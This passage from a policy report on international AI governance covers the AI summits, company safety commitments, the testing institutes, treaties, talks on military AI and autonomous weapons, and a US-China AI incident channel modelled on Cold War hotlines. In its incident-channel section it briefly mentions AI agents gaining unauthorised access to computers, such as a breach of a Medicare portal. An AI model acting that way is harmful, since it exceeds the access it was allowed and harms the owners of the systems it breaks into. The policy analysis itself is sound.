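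The same approach could work for AI rules about what middle powers buy. A group of them could require the same tests before a model goes on sale and accept each other's results. A developer would then need to pass only one set of tests to sell in many markets, and a country with few experts could rely on those of its partners. The developer could still withhold the model, as Meta did in the EU in 2024, but that would cost it more if many countries acted together. Market rules would not stop a company from training a dangerous model and using it internally.

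Some middle powers could use their role in the chip supply chain as leverage. South Korea hosts two of the three firms that make high-bandwidth memory, and Japan and the Netherlands make equipment that chip factories can't easily replace. If these countries and Taiwan made safety rules a condition of supply, even American developers would be affected. They are unlikely to try, because the Dutch firm ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington a say in where they go, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all rely on the United States for their defence.

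## What multilateral talks on AI have produced

Governments started negotiating about AI without first settling on any of these designs. Since 2023 they have held four AI summits and written one treaty, and the UN has created two new bodies. The table shows what governments agreed in each civilian forum, who stayed out, whether the result is binding and what evidence there is of compliance. Governments discuss military use in separate forums.

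| Forum | What governments agreed | Who stayed out | Binding? | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley summit, 2023** | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and needs joint study | China, from a side deal on testing | No | Scientific report delivered; testing slow to start |
| **Seoul summit, 2024** | Companies would publish safety policies | China, from the ministers' statement | No | 12 of 20 companies had published by late 2025 |
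| **Paris summit, 2025** | AI should be inclusive and sustainable | United States and Britain | No | Little to check |
| **New Delhi summit, 2026** | Countries should share AI's benefits | Neither leading power | No | Little to check |
| **G7 code of conduct, 2023** | Developers should manage risks and report on them | China, which is not in the G7 | No | Companies' own reports |
| **Council of Europe treaty, 2024** | AI must respect human rights and democracy | China, which took no part | Yes, after ratification | No ratifications in the first year |
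| **UN panel and dialogue, 2025** | A yearly scientific report and a yearly meeting | Nobody, but the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel's members | No | Panel appointed in February 2026 |
| **APEC meeting, 2026** | Members should keep discussing AI | Nobody | No | Little to check |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in declaring that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also backed a scientific report led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which came out in full in January 2025.

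Ten of the countries, though not China, went further and agreed with the EU and several leading developers that governments should help test new models before release. Politico reported the following April that only Google DeepMind had given British testers anything close to early access. By the end of 2024, however, the American and British governments had published results from their pre-release tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models.

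In Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He also warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative sector", according to Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'*. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused, with nearly opposite complaints. Vance thought governments were too eager to regulate, whereas the British government said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little about national security.

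A year later in New Delhi, the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the summit on a Friday that "we totally reject global governance of AI". By late Saturday both the United States and China had endorsed the summit's declaration, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The United States could do both with little contradiction because the declaration contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary projects such as pooling research capacity, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists the declaration's seven themes, which include wider access to AI, economic growth, science and skills as well as security and trust.

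Eighty-six countries and two international organisations initially signed the New Delhi declaration, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. That is about three times as many as signed at Bletchley, though Britain had invited only a small group.

The summits drifted from safety towards growth. Kratsios called the change of title from "AI Safety" to "AI Impact" a positive development. American policy is one reason for the drift, and the guest list is another. Most of the countries that joined after Bletchley train no frontier models, so they have much more to gain from cheaper access than from discussing how California's laboratories should test their models. India, as host, also wanted to talk about development. The draft circulated to member states in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) opened with the principle of "Welfare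 for all, Happiness of all".

### Whether companies kept the Seoul commitments

The summit in Seoul in May 2024 produced promises that outsiders could check. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised that by the Paris summit it would publish a policy setting the thresholds at which it would consider risks intolerable and explaining what it would do as a model approached them. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

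METR, which tracks these policies, found that 12 of the 20 companies had published one by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Three of the 12 had done so before the Seoul summit, so the summit could have led to at most nine of the policies. IBM, Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai were among the eight companies without a policy. Some of the eight do not train models near the frontier, which makes their lack of a policy less worrying.

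In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded the 12 policies against 65 criteria, many of them borrowed from risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them scores of 8 to 35 percent. The criteria go well beyond the Seoul text, so a company could score badly and still have kept its commitments. But the scores suggest that many of the policies are too vague for an outsider to know when the company would stop.

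Companies' conduct also caused disputes. xAI met the Paris deadline with a draft that applied only to future models, then missed its own deadline for a final version by about three months. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a detailed account of its safety tests. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments.

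The promise to stop is the hardest to check, because each company chooses its own thresholds, judges whether a model has reached them, and can rewrite the policy. Some of the other promises have since become law. California now requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine them if they don't. These voluntary promises may have mattered mainly as a draft for legislators, who could point out that companies had already agreed to them.

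### The institutes that test models

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments copied them. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States; China was not a member.

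The British and American institutes and the international network all dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February and gave more attention to crime and national security. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

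Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes kept working together after some institutes changed their names. By July 2025 they had carried out three joint testing exercises, the last on AI agents. They mainly wanted to learn how much results depend on a test's language or setup, and they didn't pass or fail any model. This is useful groundwork for an agreement, since two governments can't enforce a common safety test if they get different results from the same model. But the network can't make a developer submit a model or delay a release, and its members don't have to share what they find.

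### A treaty with large exemptions

The only binding international treaty devoted to AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Parties to the convention must make sure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use, and that people can challenge decisions that seriously affect them. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025.

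The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe, and it received none in the first year. The Biden administration signed for the United States, but ratification would normally need the approval of two thirds of the Senate.

Much of what worries people about frontier AI also falls outside the treaty:

- National defence is excluded altogether.
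- A state need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, though these must still comply with international law.
- Research and development is exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing it could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- For private companies, a state may apply the treaty's duties directly or take other measures that it considers suitable.

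A model that a company keeps in-house is therefore mostly exempt. The exception for testing might cover an accident like the break-in at Hugging Face, but each party would decide for itself whether it does. Parties must report within two years of joining on what they have done, and no inspectors check the reports. The exemptions made it easier for the United States and other countries with large security services to sign, so the treaty may have gained members by leaving out the subjects on which agreement between rivals would matter most.

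In October 2023, the G7 countries published a voluntary code through their Hiroshima process. It lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as testing models before release and securing their weights. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, opened a public reporting scheme for the code in February 2025, and 20 organisations had answered its questions by that September. The answers let outsiders compare what companies claim to do, but the OECD doesn't audit them.

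### The UN, and two rivals to it

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel summarises research once a year for the dialogue and may not prescribe policy. The dialogue brings together every UN member but ends with a summary by its chairs, so no state has to accept anything. Both are limited to civilian AI.

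The assembly agreed without a vote to create the panel and the Global Dialogue. But when it appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and the United States and Paraguay voted against. Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would help "make human control a technical reality". Kratsios, speaking in New Delhi the same month, accused forums such as the Global Dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". The panel was meant to narrow disagreement about the danger, and it will struggle to do so if the United States, the leading AI power, rejects it before reading its findings.

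China announced plans for its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025. Xi promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders that November, in what Dawn described as his first public comments on the plan. He called AI a "public good for the international community", and Chinese officials were considering Shanghai for the headquarters, TechInformed reports. The United States would be as suspicious of a rule-making body based in Shanghai as China is of American-led groups.

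The United States, by contrast, has been gathering its partners around the idea that governments should not see AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said this at a Pax Silica meeting in June 2026, where he presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Countries can join more than one of these groups, but a rule agreed in any of them would leave out at least one of the two states that matter most.

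### Military AI

Armed forces have their own set of talks, and none has yet produced a binding rule.

| Forum | What governments agreed | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| **The Hague summit, 2023** | Military AI should comply with international law | Israel; Russia was not invited |
| **US-led declaration, 2023** | Ten measures, such as testing and legal review | China and Russia |
| **Seoul summit, 2024** | A "Blueprint for Action", including human control over nuclear weapons | China |
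| **A Coruña summit, 2026** | Twenty principles for responsible use | United States and China |
| **UN weapons convention, 2026** | Two years of work on rules for autonomous weapons | Nobody, but the United States and Russia opposed a binding treaty |

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Sixty countries, including the United States and China, signed the first statement in The Hague. Computer Sweden's *Toppmöte om militär AI gav vaga resultat* reports that researchers and human rights experts pointed out that the statement didn't address AI-guided drones or the risk that AI could escalate a war. In Seoul, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed text. In A Coruña, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed that summit's text. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's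 dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict what they can do against their adversaries.

The United States launched its own political declaration at the Hague summit. The first version, in February 2023, included a promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise was missing from the final version in November, which more than 50 states had endorsed by the end of 2024. Those states promise to train operators, test systems and be able to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways, but they don't have to show anyone that they have kept these promises.

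In December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted no. Yet the American, British and French governments had declared in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of nuclear command decisions. They evidently accept the principle as their own policy but not as a demand from other states, perhaps because the resolution also referred to a future without nuclear weapons.

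### Autonomous weapons

The longest-running talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets from sensor data without further human input. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the states that have repeatedly blocked negotiations.

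At their five-yearly review conference in 2021, the convention's members agreed only to "intensify" their efforts. The ICRC (2021), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, called this a missed opportunity because most states were already willing to accept limits. Two years later the members asked a group of government experts to work out what an instrument might contain. The group's chair told a United Nations (2026) preparatory meeting that it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report defines the weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), considered the report significantly watered down but noted that a record number of states now wanted to negotiate binding rules.

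The next review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) sets out. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that negotiations begin. They did not get their way. Early on the Saturday, the conference gave government experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop" instead, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. (In the English accounts the word is "elaborate".)

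Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might see it less favourably, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). She has a point, because after 12 years the members have at least agreed to write something. The ICRC again spoke of a missed opportunity. In 2028 a single government will still be able to veto the result, and the two that opposed a binding treaty this time have given no sign of changing their minds.

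The convention's history supports both views. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind soldiers, before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China all accepted the ban, but armies could easily do without these weapons. When members failed to ban landmines in 1996, and cluster bombs a decade later, willing states wrote their own treaties outside the convention, and those three powers never joined them. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same. They would get stronger rules sooner, but the countries building most of the weapons would not take part.

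Compliance would also be hard to verify, because an inspector can't easily tell whether a drone's software waits for a human decision. Nakamitsu said that procedural disputes had prevented the conference from reviewing even how states carry out the convention's existing rules.

### Does participation fall as commitments harden?

The REAIM summits suggest that countries are less willing to sign more detailed texts. As the texts became more detailed, the number of countries signing went from 60 to 61 and then to 35. But the United States also changed government between the second and third summits, and the last text was no more binding than the first.

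On the same day in December 2025, 118 countries voted for a UN resolution demanding human control of nuclear command systems, and 167 voted for one that only arranged further discussion of military AI. The firmer text received 49 fewer votes. Some of that difference must be due to the subject, since many countries rely on an ally's nuclear weapons and are reluctant to vote against that ally.

Support for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, by contrast, barely changed as the demand grew from a report to a treaty. In 2023 a General Assembly committee voted 164 to 5 for a resolution that did little more than request a report on states' views, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The full assembly backed later resolutions by 166 to 3 in 2024 and, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025),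 by 164 to 6 in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states supported a text that called for negotiations. However, a vote in the assembly does not commit a state to sign what comes out of the negotiations.

The total number of supporters is therefore a poor guide, because the states with the most to give up are less likely to support a text as it becomes more binding. There are exceptions. The United States signed the Council of Europe's treaty but refused to sign the non-binding Paris statement five months later, mainly because the president had changed. An agreement that depends on one administration's attitude to international rules is fragile, and other governments will take that into account when they decide what to offer in return.

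### The APEC meeting in Shenzhen

The most recent talks took place on 19 November 2026, when leaders of the 21 members of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) met in Shenzhen. APEC works by consensus and makes non-binding decisions. Observers had expected China, as host, to push for AI regulation, according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro* (2026). On that subject, the leaders' 23-point text, the Shenzhen Outlook, only commends APEC's efforts to "advance discussions", such as the AI initiative that its leaders adopted in 2025. That initiative begins with AI's potential for innovation, productivity and competitiveness (APEC, 2025).

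The leaders agreed more about using AI. City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026) reports that they endorsed a separate statement on new technologies and employment and called for digital tools in health care and small businesses. The text on the Kremlin's website mentions data leaks, online fraud and unlawful uses of AI as dangers, but it sets no limit on what anyone may build.

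Trump's refusal to accept regulation was enough to keep it out of the text, because the forum needs consensus. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said in his speech, using his administration's abbreviation for super intelligence, and added that the United States would not allow it. Xi called for the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

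Anews quotes him as calling AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that "we have to be very careful in managing". His objection was to other countries writing the rules. That position leaves room for the United States to manage some of the dangers directly with China.

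## What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department met a delegation led by China's foreign ministry. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They did not hold a second round before President Joe Biden left office.

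Biden and Xi reached one agreement, in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The commitment is narrow because it does not cover conventional weapons, or AI that warns of an attack or recommends a response. Neither side can check whether the other is keeping it. It also required little concession, since neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision.

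### One summit, two texts

AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. On 20 September, Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met Bessent and US trade representative Jamieson Greer in New York. They discussed AI as well as trade, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

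Responsibility for the AI talks had passed from diplomats to the officials who negotiate tariffs. This gave each side a senior official in charge of the talks and put AI regularly on the agenda, but a trade dispute could now interrupt discussions of AI safety.

Xi began a state visit to Washington four days later. Trump wrote that day that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, while Xi said the two countries should keep it "always under human control", according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). Each government then published its own account of what they had agreed, and the table combines the two. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes and summarises the White House's account, and The Straits Times gives the Chinese foreign ministry's.

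| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November |
| **Channel** | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| **Terminology** | Both sides agreed to use "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |

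The difference in name is mostly branding, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But it could cause trouble if somebody took the term literally. Researchers usually use it for a system that far exceeds human ability, and a channel limited to such systems would exclude all the agents that caused incidents in 2026. Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* (2026) reports that the two sides would use the term for "applicable technologies", a phrase that doesn't specify which technologies are covered.

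Neither government promised to limit anything. Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. On 29 September Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

### What the incident channel still needs

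A working channel for incident warnings needs a definition of an incident, a requirement that companies report incidents to their own government, a threshold for telling the other government, named staff, and protection for sensitive information. The two governments had not publicly settled any of these by the eve of the Shenzhen summit. Bessent had said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), but officials had not explained who would receive the warnings or what would happen next.

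The definition of an incident matters most, because the other arrangements depend on it. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times whether it would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one at Australia's Medicare portal would count under Triolo's description but probably not under Chan's.

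Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A warning system suits accidents much better, because a government that had ordered an attack would not announce it and might even use the channel to pass the attack off as an accident. A government that received a report of an accident would therefore want evidence, such as the AI agent's logs, before believing it.

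A government also can't warn its rival about an incident it hasn't heard about. Triolo thinks both countries would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents. In the United States such reporting was still voluntary, and a hotline between the US and Australian governments would not have made OpenAI tell Australia about the Medicare breach any sooner. China has required network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours since November 2025. But those rules seem to apply mainly to operators whose own networks are affected, so a developer whose agent broke into someone else's network might not have to report it.

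The alert threshold is a compromise between too many alerts and too few. If each of OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations had set off an international alert, the staff would soon have treated alerts as routine. But a threshold of serious harm means the warning arrives after the damage. Sisson would want any incident affecting nuclear command systems, or infrastructure of similar importance, to reach both leaders quickly.

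Triolo suggests staffing the channel with technical specialists in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. He also thinks that whether it survives tense periods depends on how well it protects sensitive information. An alert could reveal what a company's unreleased model can do, or describe an unrepaired software flaw. One solution would be to send a short first message explaining what happened and that nobody intended an attack, and to send the technical details after the repair.

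### What Bessent said about military AI

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI. The United States did not immediately publish its own account (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

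The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (reported by The Straits Times). According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement.

News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump, Xi and Putin did put another matter in writing, issuing a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They may have left AI out because Putin would have had to accept any wording on it, but Trump and Xi could have published their own statement on AI.

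It is hard to say what the two countries agreed to without a text. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing its target, while "major military actions" might cover only the start of a war. Later in the interview Bessent said that no major operation should be launched without a human involved, which would let an officer approve an attack and leave software to pick every target. Involvement is also a weaker requirement than control, the word Biden and Xi used in 2024, though Bessent's version covers many more weapons than theirs did.

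Both armed forces could probably continue their plans under such an understanding. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He welcomed the principle, but warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless somebody defines which decisions humans must make. A person would then still be involved, but would contribute very little.

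### From "exactly where it is" to "moderate regulations"

Trump's own remarks went beyond military AI. According to Frudd, he told Fox News after the summit that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". At the White House on 20 November he said that they would do "some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that nobody has announced what these would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

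This is compatible with Trump's speech to APEC, which left room for a deal with China. It is harder to reconcile with his refusal in September to work with Xi on governing AI at all. In under two months, he changed either his mind or how he talks about the issue. KJZZ notes that technology outages in the United States had been growing and that Trump had replaced the White House's cyber director, so he had a domestic reason to sound more cautious. Because his position changed so quickly, it could change back, and China presumably knows this.

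It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place as a separate meeting. Bessent said that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report of 11 November. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. The presidents discussed AI on 19 November, and both governments may count that as the exchange. The trade talks are better documented. China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, as Ng reports.

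The next opportunity is the G20 summit at Trump's golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). On 4 December he told reporters only that China would be represented, without saying by whom, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026). The G20 itself is unlikely to produce rules. The United States has asked it not to govern AI, as Stan reports, and is narrowing its agenda to a few economic priorities, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026). Any agreement on AI in Miami would more likely come from a meeting between the two presidents.

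### Chip controls as leverage

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In December 2025 Trump relaxed the restrictions by allowing Nvidia to sell the H200, a powerful but older chip, under licence, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The rule of 16 November 2026 on data centres abroad tightened them again, three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

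The Commerce Department issued the new rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, therefore also runs a department that helped write the latest restrictions on China. He may see the two jobs as compatible, since he says the American lead brought China to the talks. In May he said that the United States would write its own best practices and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal.

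There is good evidence that export controls have bargaining value. In November 2025 the United States suspended for a year a rule extending its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended new restrictions on rare earths, metals that many industries need. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he wanted looser limits on advanced chips, according to The Korea Times.

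The 2025 bargain secured minerals but no limits on AI. To get such limits, the United States would have to offer to relax its export controls in return, and it has made no such offer publicly. Bessent said on 20 November that he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports, according to Mint. Trump said the same day that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling it none, according to KJZZ. A government that sees export controls as its way of staying ahead will find it hard to trade them away.

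The leverage may also be shrinking. Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tries to build its own chips, and Trump warned that if the United States won't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". China also has leverage. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule. China had also suspended a ban on US-bound exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have industrial and military uses, but the suspension was due to expire later that month, as The Straits Times notes.

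### Chip controls and trust

Critics of the controls argue that China won't make agreements on AI with a country that is trying to hold it back. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said after the September visit that fairness meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". His remarks appear in *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Los Angeles Times supplement that Chinese state media paid for. Bessent said in November that "we must stay ahead". Chinese commentators described in Asia Times (2026) expect further restrictions and think these will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

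Yet the controls have not stopped the talks. Xi greeted Trump at the airport two days after the new rule, and China called their discussions "positive and constructive". Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Trump was Xi's "best option" because China needs to stop the spiral of export controls. If she is right, fear of more controls is helping to keep China in the talks. But China wants chips from them, and its willingness to talk doesn't show that it would accept a limit on AI in exchange.

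An incident channel also requires little trust, because either side can doubt a message without having given anything up. A cap on training would require much more, and export controls could make that trust harder to build. Most plans for verifying a cap depend on tracking chips, and American officials want to track the same chips to catch smugglers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in chips made for the Chinese market, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features. Nvidia denied that there were any. A government that sees location checks as something the United States uses against it will be slow to accept them from an inspector.

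So the argument about trust does not hold for the modest steps taken so far, but it looks stronger for an actual limit. The argument about leverage is untested. The United States could test both at once by offering to license more chip exports to China if China declared its largest training runs, and by agreeing to declare its own.

### The hotline of 1963

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people have likened the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from Khrushchev. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum on a direct link the following June. The link used teleprinters rather than a red telephone, and it was running between Washington and Moscow by the end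 of August 1963.

The memorandum settled many of the practical questions that remain open for AI. It specified the cable's route, the equipment, the encryption and the languages, and it required each side to keep the link working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader. It did not define an emergency, but this mattered little because the leaders themselves would decide when to use the link.

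The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviets that the aircraft were only going to investigate. An AI channel would similarly let one side explain an alarming event before the other misreads it.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer model. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war. This promise defined an incident and set a threshold for reporting it. The agreement did not need to impose reporting duties on companies, because the two countries' armed forces held the weapons. With AI, an employee of a private firm is likely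 to be the first to notice an incident, and may not want to tell anyone.

Limits on nuclear weapons followed soon after both agreements, but the dates don't show that the links led to the limits. The United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water in August 1963, less than two months after the hotline memorandum, and signed their first missile limits eight months after the 1971 agreement. Negotiations on a test ban had already begun in 1958 and those on missiles in 1969, and fear of nuclear war probably produced both the links and the limits.

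Communication links have more clearly helped states carry out limits they had already accepted. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open permanent centres for exchanging notifications, which later carried much of the information their missile treaties required. An AI channel with technical staff could eventually carry declarations of training runs in the same way.

Other rivals have had hotlines for decades without agreeing on limits. Indian and Pakistani military commanders have had one since 1971, but their countries have never capped their nuclear arsenals. The United States and China set up a hotline between their presidents in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China also suspended talks with the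 United States on nuclear arms control in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Xi was still trying to stop those sales when he came to Washington in 2026.
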